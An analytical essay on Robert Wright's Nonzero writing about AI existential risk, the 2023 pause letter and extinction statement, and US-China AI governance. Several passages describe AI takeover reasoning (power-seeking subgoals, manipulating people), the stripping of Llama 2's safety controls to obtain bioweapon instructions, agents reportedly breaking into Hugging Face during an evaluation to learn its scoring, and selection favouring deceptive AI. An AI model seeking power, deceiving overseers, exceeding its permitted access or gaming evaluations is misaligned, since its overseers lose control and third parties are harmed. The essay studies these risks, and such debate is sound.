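# Robert Wright's Nonzero on AI existential risk and the 2023 safety statements

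## Nonzero and the three AI warnings of spring 2023

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who runs the Nonzero newsletter and podcast. Much of his work there concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In the spring of 2023, three public warnings introduced a wide audience to the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might pose such a risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months (the pause letter). Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, left Google and spoke about the dangers of AI. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, then published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). Wright agreed that alarm was warranted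 but remained agnostic about the scenario in which an AI system seizes power. He argued that hostility between the United States and China would defeat any serious effort to govern AI.

### The non-zero-sum idea

Robert Wright's newsletter takes its name from *Nonzero*, his 1999 book about the direction of history. The book (2001 edition) starts from a distinction in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game such as tennis or chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can all gain or all lose together. Wright's example is the crew of Apollo 13, the American spacecraft that broke down on its way to the moon in 1970. The three astronauts would either all get home or all die, so their interests coincided completely. In most human dealings, interests coincide only partly.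 A merchant and a customer can both gain from a sale and still quarrel over the price.

Nonzero argues that history follows a repeating sequence. New technologies allow new kinds of mutually profitable dealings, and social structures then evolve to realize those gains. Societies grow larger and more complex as a result, from the hunter-gatherer village to the global economy. Wright allowed that the strong often exploit the weak in such dealings and that some leave everyone worse off, but he held that the gains outweigh the losses over the long run. He saw the next stage as some form of order on a planetary scale. He called it a test of political and moral imagination that humanity could fail, warning that "we could blow up the world".

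The political scientist Francis Fukuyama admired the book but doubted that it could guide policy. In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, he pointed out that most games have several stable outcomes and that the players may well settle on a bad one. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We therefore can't infer much from a trend over millennia about what one generation will do. Fukuyama wrote that planetary governance might come only after nuclear war or environmental collapse, and might then take the form of a police state. The objection is a good one, since nations may fail to make an agreement even when all of them would gain from it. Wright seems to recognize its strength. In June 2026, he told Fortune that he hoped it would not take "a true catastrophe"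 for people to take international coordination seriously (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*).

### The Apocalypse Aversion Project

Wright co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a site for video conversations between writers and scholars, in 2005. His own programme, The Wright Show, became Robert Wright's Nonzero in 2022, according to *Politics, human nature, and tips on averting the apocalypse*, his newsletter's description of itself. He had launched a paid edition of the newsletter in January 2021 and given it a mission he called the Apocalypse Aversion Project.

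He reasoned in *Introducing the Apocalypse Aversion Project* that people in America and elsewhere were getting drawn into "mind-warping tribal combat" and so were ignoring threats to the whole planet. He wanted to use the newsletter to work out what could be done about this, and hoped it would lead to a book, a movement or a collection of practical resources. In *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world* (2021), he told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the title was "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", "though not as tongue-in-cheek as I'd like".

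That interview gives the clearest link between the project and the book. Wright saw climate change, bioweapons, weapons in space, human genetic engineering and AI as non-zero-sum problems among nations. In an arms race, for example, both sides can save money and lower the chance of disaster by agreeing to hold back. He thought somebody had to reduce distrust between governments as well as design such agreements, because governments that distrust each other will not sign them. He stressed the biases that lead people to excuse their own side's conduct and blame the other side's on bad character, and he recommended "cognitive empathy", which means trying to understand how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily sympathising.

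Wiblin objected that people had been preaching such virtues since written records began, with modest results. Wright conceded that it was a "heavy lift" but defended it as a long shot with a very large benefit if it succeeded. He also used "existential" more loosely than its strict definition, which would include a virus that killed every human being but not the Black Death, from which humanity recovered. His project covered both kinds of disaster. He spoke of "quasi-existential threats" and said that most catastrophes would not kill everyone.

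AI was among Wright's concerns from the start, though not yet the main one. When Wiblin suggested that an advanced AI system might act against human interests, Wright mentioned the old thought experiment about a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, then soon moved on to what the United States and China might do while they suspected each other. An illustration published with the launch of the paid edition listed AI among the "near term" dangers. Wright (2023) returned to that illustration in September 2023, in *Chances of averting apocalypse rise!*, and wrote that after ChatGPT he would move AI to the "present" dangers.

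Wright himself changed his mind after using the technology. As a young reporter in 1983, he had interviewed Hinton about neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and by his own account he missed the point entirely. Forty years later, he gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 a layered story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. It answered with one word, "schadenfreude". Wright told Lichtenberg that this persuaded him that the model could take another person's perspective. One well-chosen word is weak evidence for that conclusion, but perspective-taking was the subject of the book he was then under contract to write.

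### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

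The signatories described a race to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones. They also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Akhil (2023) added discrimination, autonomous weapons, intellectual property theft and environmental damage to these harms in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the institute's newsletter of 31 March.

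Several of these harms are cases of misuse, in which the danger comes from people using AI maliciously, recklessly or negligently rather than from any aims of the AI itself. The same newsletter gives an example from the document on risks that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4. Someone could use a commercially available drug-discovery model to generate more than 40,000 toxic agents, including the nerve agent VX, in roughly six hours.

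The request was narrower than some of its critics and supporters supposed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not cover all AI research or products already on sale. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside auditors would check compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They believed a halt was feasible because societies had held back other technologies, such as human cloning and the alteration of inheritable human genes.

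The best-known signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

No pause followed. Six months later the institute credited the letter with starting a public conversation about existential risk, but conceded in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. The demand that every important developer take part helps explain why the call failed. A company that stopped alone would have lost ground to its rivals, so each had a reason to carry on even if all of them would have been safer stopping together. This is Fukuyama's prisoner's dilemma among companies, and the letter offered no way out of it except government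 action.

### Hinton's departure from Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton, then 75, said he had left Google after ten years so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had no complaint against the company, which he called a "proper steward" of the technology. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported his more immediate worries that fake text and images might leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, that "bad actors" would be hard to stop from misusing AI, and that AI might take away more than the drudgery in people's work. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, but he too thought that companies should not build larger systems until they knew whether they could control them.

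He had also changed his mind about how soon the larger danger might arrive. Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but in March 2023 he told CBS that it might take 20 years or less. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people.

Two days after the Times interview, Hinton explained his change of mind at a conference, as Brown recounts in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Yet models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain and seemed to know a thousand times as much as any one person. Many identical copies of a model can also run on different machines and immediately share whatever one of them learns, whereas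 a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics to other people slowly. In remarks to the BBC reported by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who each instantly knew whatever any of the others had learned.

Hinton's deepest worry was AI takeover, in which an AI system pursuing its own goals seizes power from humans. He argued that a system must be able to break a task into smaller goals to be useful, and that control over its surroundings helps with almost any task. A capable system would therefore discover that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", whatever its makers had asked of it. It would not need a body or weapons, Hinton added, because a machine that had read everything Machiavelli wrote could manipulate people into acting for it. He was reasoning about what a clever system would tend to do, and in 2023 he offered this as a worry about the future. He had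 no remedy to propose.

Hinton did find one reason for hope. Because an AI takeover would be bad for everyone, he said, "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat" and ought to be able to cooperate to stop it. This reasoning has the same structure as Wright's Apollo 13 example, and Wright later drew on Hinton in his argument about China. But in the same talk Hinton called it naive to expect a halt to AI development, because Google had to compete with Microsoft, and the United States with China. He did not reconcile the two remarks, but both can be true, since a shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate without removing their reasons to race.

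### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety released the third warning, a 22-word statement, on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The center kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short in the hope of opening up discussion, explaining that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. People who privately fear a catastrophe may keep quiet if they think they are alone, and a public list of names shows them that others share their fear.

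More than 300 people had signed the statement when it was released, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI companies, also signed. Other signers included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben. Professors at Chinese universities signed too, which matters for cooperation between the United States and China. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

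The statement had to leave out detail to win agreement on this scale. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. The heads of AI companies could sign it without committing to slow down, whereas the pause letter had asked a specific group of companies to take a specific action.

The statement did not explain how extinction might come about. Shortly before its release, the center had published a discussion of Bengio's views, which DW summarised. Bengio thought a malicious person might order an AI system to do something terrible. Disaster could also come without malice, if the makers of a system specified its goal badly or the system adopted a harmful subgoal on the way to a harmless end. Over a longer period, something like natural selection might favour AI systems that looked after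 themselves. The word "extinction" covered all of these possibilities, so a signatory could endorse the statement while doubting that a machine would ever seize power.

In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went beyond the statement and named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that also needed attention. He argued that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war and should now make the same effort on AI. On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, referred to a possible extinction risk from AI in her annual State of the Union address. The Future of Life Institute took this as a sign of how far the discussion had shifted.

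## How Nonzero judged the warnings, March to September 2023

Wright had expressed alarm about AI before any of the three warnings appeared. NonZero Newsletter's *Sitemap*, a list of everything the newsletter published in 2023, places his essay "OK, it's time to freak out about AI" in mid-March, shortly before the pause letter.

A month earlier he had treated the subject more lightly. In *Earthling*, his weekly news round-up, Wright (2023) described two journalists' unsettling conversations with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. It had told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do destructive things, and might eventually do dangerous things themselves. Wright's only comment was that he hoped Bing Chat would learn from its mistakes, as Microsoft had promised.

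### What "freak out" meant

Some readers of the March essay disliked its title. One commented at NonZero Newsletter that people should think about practical measures instead of freaking out. In a reply that is evidently his, Wright explained that he did not mean "take leave of our senses". He wanted people to recognize the danger and start thinking about what to do. For example, somebody decides which texts an AI system learns from, and he thought alarming people about possible misuse was one way to get them to think about that choice.

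He was much less ready to accept the idea of AI takeover. When another reader described a system that "aims to seize power by default", Wright answered that this anthropomorphized the machine and asked for evidence that it had any such aim. The reader then restated the worry in less human terms, saying that the system calculates that more resources would help it meet its goal, and that nobody yet knows how to specify a goal that prevents this. When someone else made a similar point about paper clips, Wright suggested that a superintelligence might have goals that did not require maximal power.

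That suggestion does little to weaken the argument for takeover, which depends only on the premise that power is useful for most goals. A few harmless exceptions are reassuring only if developers know how to give a system one of those goals. His question about evidence was better, because in the spring of 2023 the case for takeover, including Hinton's, rested mainly on reasoning about what a capable system would do.

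### First reports of the pause letter

Wright was sympathetic to slowing AI down but doubted that anyone could do it. In his *Earthling* of 24 March 2023, he answered "Maybe" to a proposal by Sigal Samuel of Vox to slow the technology deliberately, then explained how competition between companies and fear of China stood in the way.

Wright first reported on the pause letter a week later, in his *Earthling* of 31 March 2023. He gave as much attention to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had refused to sign it and whom Wright called a "famous AI Cassandra". Yudkowsky had written in TIME that the letter was better than nothing but asked for far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die once AI became smarter than people, so he wanted a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide". Wright quoted this without endorsing or disputing it.

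NonZero Newsletter also covered AI stories that weren't about extinction. Its *Earthling* of 7 April, which Wright wrote with his colleague Andrew Day, discussed a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 300 million full-time jobs while raising the world's output by 7 percent. On 5 May, four days after Hinton's interview, *Neocon propaganda outlet busted!* (2023) reported that scientists at the University of Texas had used a language model to reconstruct people's unspoken thoughts from brain scans. The danger was still remote, since the scientists had to spend a long time training a separate model for each person.

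On 21 April, in *The world’s very big AI test*, Wright (2023) set out the reasoning he would rely on for the rest of the year. He conceded that many of the warnings had "a grandiose, sci-fi sound" that invited scepticism, but held that the argument for international regulation "doesn't depend on exotic, distant scenarios", because the AI of that year was dangerous enough. For example, someone in one country might release bots that hacked computers and got better at it as they spread. In the extreme case, the bots could take down the internet.

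Wright made his most practical case for a pause in the same column. He drew on the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who had written in the Financial Times that the major laboratories were waiting for new chips. Hogarth expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the computing power of the largest existing ones, so governments had until the end of 2023 to take control of access to the hardware. Wright thought training was a good stage to intervene because it takes so much computing power, for so long, that a laboratory would struggle to hide it. He hoped that a pause would make room for a "sustained global conversation about AI".

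### The spring podcasts

Wright's podcast guests disagreed widely about the danger. In his *Earthling* of 14 April 2023, Wright announced a debate on the perils of AI between Roko Mijic and Alexander Campbell, which he moderated. The version for paying subscribers ran an hour longer than the public one, which Bloggingheads.tv lists under 18 April. Ten days after that, he reissued a conversation with Yudkowsky, *Golden Oldie [2010]: AI, Evolution, and the Singularity* (Wright, 2023). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow.

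Wright then talked to a sceptic, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. In *Is AI Anxiety Overblown?* (Wright, 2023), recorded on 10 May, Lee doubted both the singularity and the prediction that AI would wipe out jobs. They also discussed how an AI system would take over and whether it would "even want to", which is close to the question Wright had put to his readers in March. Later in May, Samuel Hammond came on to discuss a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. Wright had not made up his mind about takeover, and his choice of guests fits that.

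### The column of 2 June

Wright gave his fullest judgement in *Are AI luminaries too freaked out by their creation?* (Wright, 2023), three days after the Center for AI Safety released its statement. He began by comparing the statement's signatories with those of the pause letter. He wrote that the new list had a "significantly higher AI eminence quotient", with Hinton, Bengio, the heads of three leading companies and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. It also had a "lower clown quotient", because Elon Musk was not on it.

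He was less happy with the word "extinction". Among people alarmed about AI, he wrote, it suggests a machine that seizes power and disposes of humans as a nuisance. He wondered whether that was the danger that most needed the world's attention.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and two co-authors objected that "extinction from AI" implied "an autonomous rogue agent" and so overlooked people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that any harm a rogue AI might do was far more likely to come much earlier, from a "rogue human" with AI's help. Critics of AI had been arguing among themselves since the pause letter, which according to Axios (2023) split them into factions as well as dividing them from AI's boosters.

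"That's probably true," Wright replied. He imagined someone sending out robot hackers to disable power grids or a network of satellites, or social media bots to enrage a rival political tribe. He also pointed out that a rogue human might use AI to engineer a virus that could cause human extinction. The virus example supports Narayanan's claim about who is the likelier culprit, but it weakens his reading of the statement, because someone who thought misuse could lead to extinction could sign it without believing in rogue machines.

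Bruce Schneier, a security expert, seems to have been such a person. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects annoying machines to come long before belligerent ones. Schneier concluded that people would see new security risks coming in good time. He worried instead about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker defeat every system of the same type. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

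Wright guessed at two reasons the signatories spoke of extinction. Some, such as Hinton, seemed "genuinely haunted" by it. Others may have decided to "turn up the volume" because the pause letter, which mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, had produced little political action. Both guesses are plausible, though Hinton's fear of takeover did not lead him to dismiss misuse, since Prakash reported that Hinton had also warned of "bad actors". The center itself said it wanted to make a difficult subject easier to discuss.

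Wright then made a claim in two parts:

- Even if AI comes nowhere near causing extinction, it is "definitely a very big risk" once one adds up all its possible bad consequences.
- AI is extremely hard to regulate, and governing it well will take very creative new laws, international as well as national.

Wright thought that limiting AI's harm without losing too many of its benefits would be a lot to ask even of a well-run government, and he did not consider his own well run. So he did not blame the signatories for wanting to "grab people and shake them by the shoulders".

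Wright ended with an analogy from Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who had helped organize the pause letter. Tegmark likened AI to an asteroid on course for Earth, a danger that would make nations put aside their other priorities and cooperate. Wright thought people who doubted the rogue AI scenario could accept a similar idea, that AI's more ordinary disturbances might together amount to a storm that reached every nation and shook its major institutions. That "may not be an existential threat", he wrote, "but it's enough to make you want to press pause". He still held this view in June 2026, when he told Lichtenberg about a coming "earthquake" that would be cultural, political and psychological as well as economic.

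### The Coming Wave

In September 2023, Wright welcomed Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* as the first big book on AI of the ChatGPT era, though he had not quite finished it. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the company Inflection AI, had written about AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Wright noted that the book paid little attention to scenarios in which a superintelligence crushes humanity. "Like me, he's agnostic about those scenarios," Wright wrote, and both men thought that people should in any case concentrate on more immediate dangers.

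Wright put AI and biotechnology at the top of his list of apocalyptic perils because their spread is so hard to control and because small groups, or even one person, could use them to do massive damage. He did not think they were necessarily more destructive than the world's 13,000 nuclear warheads. AI also makes biotechnology more dangerous by speeding up biological research in general and giving malicious people new tools for manipulating organic material. Suleyman expected that within decades an AI model would be able to produce a new compound or a whole organism from a few sentences of instruction. Wright took some comfort from "decades" but noted that the dangers would grow gradually along the way.

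Wright cited a current example from Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who had just told a meeting of US senators that his team needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. The altered model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly replied that the same instructions were already on the internet. "Fair enough," Wright wrote, but he expected later models to do more than search. Suleyman had been at DeepMind when it built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and so knew how much AI could add to biology.

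Suleyman wrote that containing these technologies looked impossible and yet had to be possible. Wright preferred to say that containment was possible in principle but would happen only if people gave the problem massively more attention.

Despite his agnosticism, Wright returned to the subject of AI takeover in his June 2026 book, *The God Test*. According to Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, he argues in the book that evolutionary and market pressures may reward deception in AI systems. This partly answers his own objection of March 2023, since selection can make a system deceptive whether or not it wants power in any human sense.

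### Whether a storm justifies a pause

Wright's argument for a pause holds only if AI will do a great deal of harm and delay would reduce that harm enough to outweigh the drawbacks of waiting, which include people getting AI's benefits later.

Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, objected that human beings advance through trial and error and will do so with AI. This objection is stronger against Wright than against Yudkowsky, because people can correct many of the harms in Wright's storm after they appear, as they have with earlier technologies, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Wright's best reply is that some harms short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, are also too large for trial and error.

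The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, wanted supporters of a pause to explain how AI differs from other technologies and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He thought Yudkowsky's position was consistent, though he did not share it. On that view, AI could become to us what we are to orangutans, and training should resume only when we can explain mathematically why our systems will do nothing bad. Aaronson was "deeply confused" by other people who had signed the letter. Wright can explain how AI differs, since he thinks its effects are unusually broad and it is unusually hard to govern. It is less clear when his pause would end. The Future of Life Institute also argued that societies needed time to adapt, but there is no obvious test for when a society has adapted enough.

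Wright also based much of his case on AI that already existed, while the pause letter covered only the training of more powerful systems. The more of the storm that comes from models already on sale, the less a halt to training would do about it.

The difficulty of regulation, the other half of his claim, counts both for and against a pause. It is a reason to start early, before the technology gets further ahead of the law. But nations would be unlikely to write creative new international laws in six months, and a much longer halt would have greater drawbacks and need stronger enforcement, which governments could abuse. The storm is a fair argument for a short pause if governments use it to prepare. It does not support the indefinite worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wanted, which, unlike a short pause, depends on something like the extinction premise.

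As an agnostic, Wright could have used that premise too. Someone who doesn't know whether AI will take over cannot treat the chance as zero, and even a small chance of an irreversible disaster strengthens the case for delay. He probably left it out because he wanted to persuade people who found such talk absurd. He later seems to have combined the two ideas in his book *The God Test*. A reader's review describes the book as arguing that we should not be certain how AI will turn out but should still slow down or pause.

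### Rogue humans and rogue machines

The dispute between Narayanan and the signatories matters less when a measure works against both dangers, as some do. Control over advanced chips, for instance, would limit what both reckless companies and malicious groups could build. A halt to training delays both more capable tools for criminals and more capable systems with goals of their own, which helps explain how people with such different fears could sign one letter.

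Other measures work against either misuse or danger from the system itself, but not both. A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are and monitoring their requests, unless it has released the model for anyone to alter, as Meta had. These checks don't help if the danger comes from the system itself. Its developers would then have to find out what goals it had acquired and contain it during training and testing, before any customer used it. A government that took Narayanan's ordering as settled might put off this work until it was too late.

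In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. The break-in counts against Narayanan's expectation that rogue humans would do such damage much earlier than rogue AI, although his category of negligent people might include whoever failed to contain the agents.

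Narayanan's later position is close to the view behind Wright's storm metaphor. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), he, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right about the pace, institutions may get some of the time Wright wanted, even without a pause. But slow adoption does not protect against systems that do damage during testing, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

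## The argument against a cold war with China, March to August 2023

Wright thought that even a well-run government would find AI hard to regulate. Between March and August 2023 he also argued that growing hostility between the United States and China would make regulation close to impossible. He called this hostility, which also extended to Russia, Cold War II.

### Fear as a business incentive

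In his column of 24 March, Wright wrote that competing AI companies are even harder to restrain when they can point to a foreign power that might overtake them all. Samuel, the Vox journalist, had asked an unnamed Microsoft executive whether the United States should slow down. The executive said that the country couldn't risk it, because it was in a "two-horse race" with China, and recommended treating the race like the old competition with Russia.

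Wright therefore predicted that AI companies would acquire an interest in keeping the public afraid, like the arms manufacturers that had for decades funded think tanks and politicians who exaggerated foreign threats. He saw something similar in the Hill & Valley Forum, a group with Silicon Valley money that supported a ban on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. The night before TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress, the forum held a dinner for 200 politicians and technology executives. The Washington Times (2023) listed Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House, and the investor Peter Thiel among the scheduled speakers. The organiser, Jacob Helberg, said, "We're priming Congress to be ready for this testimony." The Intercept (2024) reported that Helberg worked for the military contractor Palantir and so stood to gain from worse relations with China.

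The prediction has held up well. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI plan. But not all the companies gain from hostility. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wanted to sell to China and called limits on its exports "misguided".

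A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who warn about China are sincere. Its better evidence against a race is that China's main AI plan is mostly about spreading AI through the economy, and never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Helen Toner of Georgetown University had already made a related objection in Samuel's article, that a race implies a finish line and AI has none, as CSET, her research centre, reported.

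### From Altman's proposal to a new foreign policy

In mid-May Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license companies that build powerful AI. He added that "to be effective we do need something global" and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. Wright found this call for global action more interesting than the licensing proposal. In his 19 May column he connected it with a new Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans, and 70 percent of Trump supporters, said AI could threaten civilization.

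The American nationalist right had opposed global governance for half a century. Wright hoped that fear of AI might weaken this opposition, though he admitted that it was a long shot. The poll is weak evidence even for that, since a voter who fears AI might want the United States to stay ahead of China rather than admit foreign inspectors. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, told Altman at the hearing that regulation would never quite work without "the China part of it", but he did not explain what he wanted to do about China.

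Wright (2023) set out his own proposal in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, which appeared in Nonzero on June 7 and, slightly altered, in the Washington Post. He called for a change in US foreign policy as large as the one that George Kennan, an American diplomat, had helped bring about in 1947 with an article proposing to "contain" the Soviet Union. But Wright wanted the United States to turn towards engagement and draw China into an international effort to guide AI.

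Wright again avoided relying on AI takeover. According to the summary published by the website Russia Matters, the harms he listed in *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (Wright, 2023) were waves of unemployment, new weapons for partisans online, and better tools for hackers and for people who lure the vulnerable into "dark worlds". He then asked whether AI, rather than Cold War II, should be "the organizing principle of U.S. foreign policy".

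Kennan later criticized what others made of containment. Responsible Statecraft (2023) described him as a dissident against its excessive militarization, which makes him a better model for Wright's purpose than the comparison first suggests.

### The premises

The argument in these columns has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules for AI must cover every country.
2. Enforcing them will take intrusive monitoring, and governments will have to revise them often.
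3. Governments will accept this only if they trust each other to some degree.
4. A cold war destroys that trust.
5. The United States should therefore make AI, and not Cold War II, the organizing principle of its foreign policy.

The best defence of worldwide coverage came from Mustafa Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer in *The AI power paradox*, published in Foreign Affairs in August 2023. Partial cooperation on climate change does some good, because every country's cuts in carbon emissions add to the total. Their article argues that AI is different because people can copy a dangerous model across borders, so the world is only as safe as its worst-governed country.

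This is convincing for models that anyone can download or steal, but less so for training the most powerful systems, which few countries can afford. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, estimated that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or run by American companies, and about 15 percent was Chinese. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate most frontier training without a worldwide treaty. This arrangement might not last, because capabilities soon become cheap. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that, within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source developers had matched it with a model less than one-sixtieth of its size.

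### The arms-control precedent

Wright cited Hinton to support his claim that bitter competition with China would make it impossible to govern AI. But Hinton drew hope from the nuclear arms-control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War. Altman's example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, was also founded during the Cold War, in 1957, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which almost every country has since joined, followed in 1968. If enemies could agree on inspections then, it isn't obvious why the United States and China would first have to become friendlier.

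Wright (2023) answered this on 11 August in *AI's Oppenheimer moment*. He accepted that rivals will cooperate when they fear the same disaster, as they did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But a nuclear weapons programme is large and conspicuous, depends on exotic materials, and belongs to a government, so each superpower could check fairly well whether the other was keeping its promises. By contrast, private companies do most of the work on AI, along with small, obscure teams, some of which build on models that anyone can download. The technology also changes so fast that rules soon go out of date.

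Wright concluded that, in addition to formal inspections, governments would need "organic transparency", the informal knowledge that crosses borders when countries trade, scientists collaborate and people make friends. Scientists who work with a foreign laboratory, for example, may hear about a dangerous project long before an inspector does. He expected readers to object that such contact would give American ideas to China's companies and armed forces. He acknowledged the risk but thought it ruled out engagement only between countries that actively wish each other harm.

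His answer is stronger for finished models than for their training. As he had noted in April, a large training run is hard to hide. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed applying arms control methods to advanced chips and data centres for much the same reason. Inspectors can count buildings and machines even when relations between the two governments are poor.

Even hardware is hard to track, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The gap is consistent with chip smuggling. A finished model is far easier to hide than a server, and it needs far fewer chips to run than it did to train. Wright's case for organic transparency is strongest for finished models, because no inspector could search every computer that might hold a copy.

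The history of arms control also supports his argument more than he noticed. He mentioned that the world's nuclear stockpile had fallen from 64,000 warheads in 1985 to about a fifth of that. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union that year, so the reductions accompanied or followed the end of the Cold War. The 1972 treaty came during an earlier thaw. Hostile powers can agree to limit their arms, but they disarmed on a large scale only after relations had improved.

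The agreements may also have helped to bring about the improvement. Bremmer and Suleyman likewise wrote that strong AI governance would itself ease tensions between the two countries. If so, Wright may have had the order wrong, and a modest agreement between suspicious governments could be the way to build trust.

### Cooperation on AI alone

Wright admired the article, calling it terrifying and encouraging in NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning*. He was glad that a journal read by the foreign policy establishment had published it, and he noted that Bremmer and Suleyman were even willing to consider joint American and Chinese cyber operations against the spread of dangerous AI.

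Wright's "biggest complaint" was that they were not radical enough. They hoped to create "areas of commonality" on AI while the United States and China kept quarrelling about everything else. But they had also written that one badly governed country could undo the whole system, and that the dangers might be existential. If so, Wright argued, cooperation on AI matters far more than the issues that divide the two countries, and both should give those issues lower priority in their foreign policy. He called for "a broader and deeper detente".

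High stakes aren't enough to make Wright's case, because he also has to show that a broad détente is achievable and that a narrow agreement would fail without it. Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that a narrow agreement is quicker, since the two countries would not have to make progress on Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea first. The better precedents for their approach are the nuclear agreements that the superpowers signed while still competing everywhere else.

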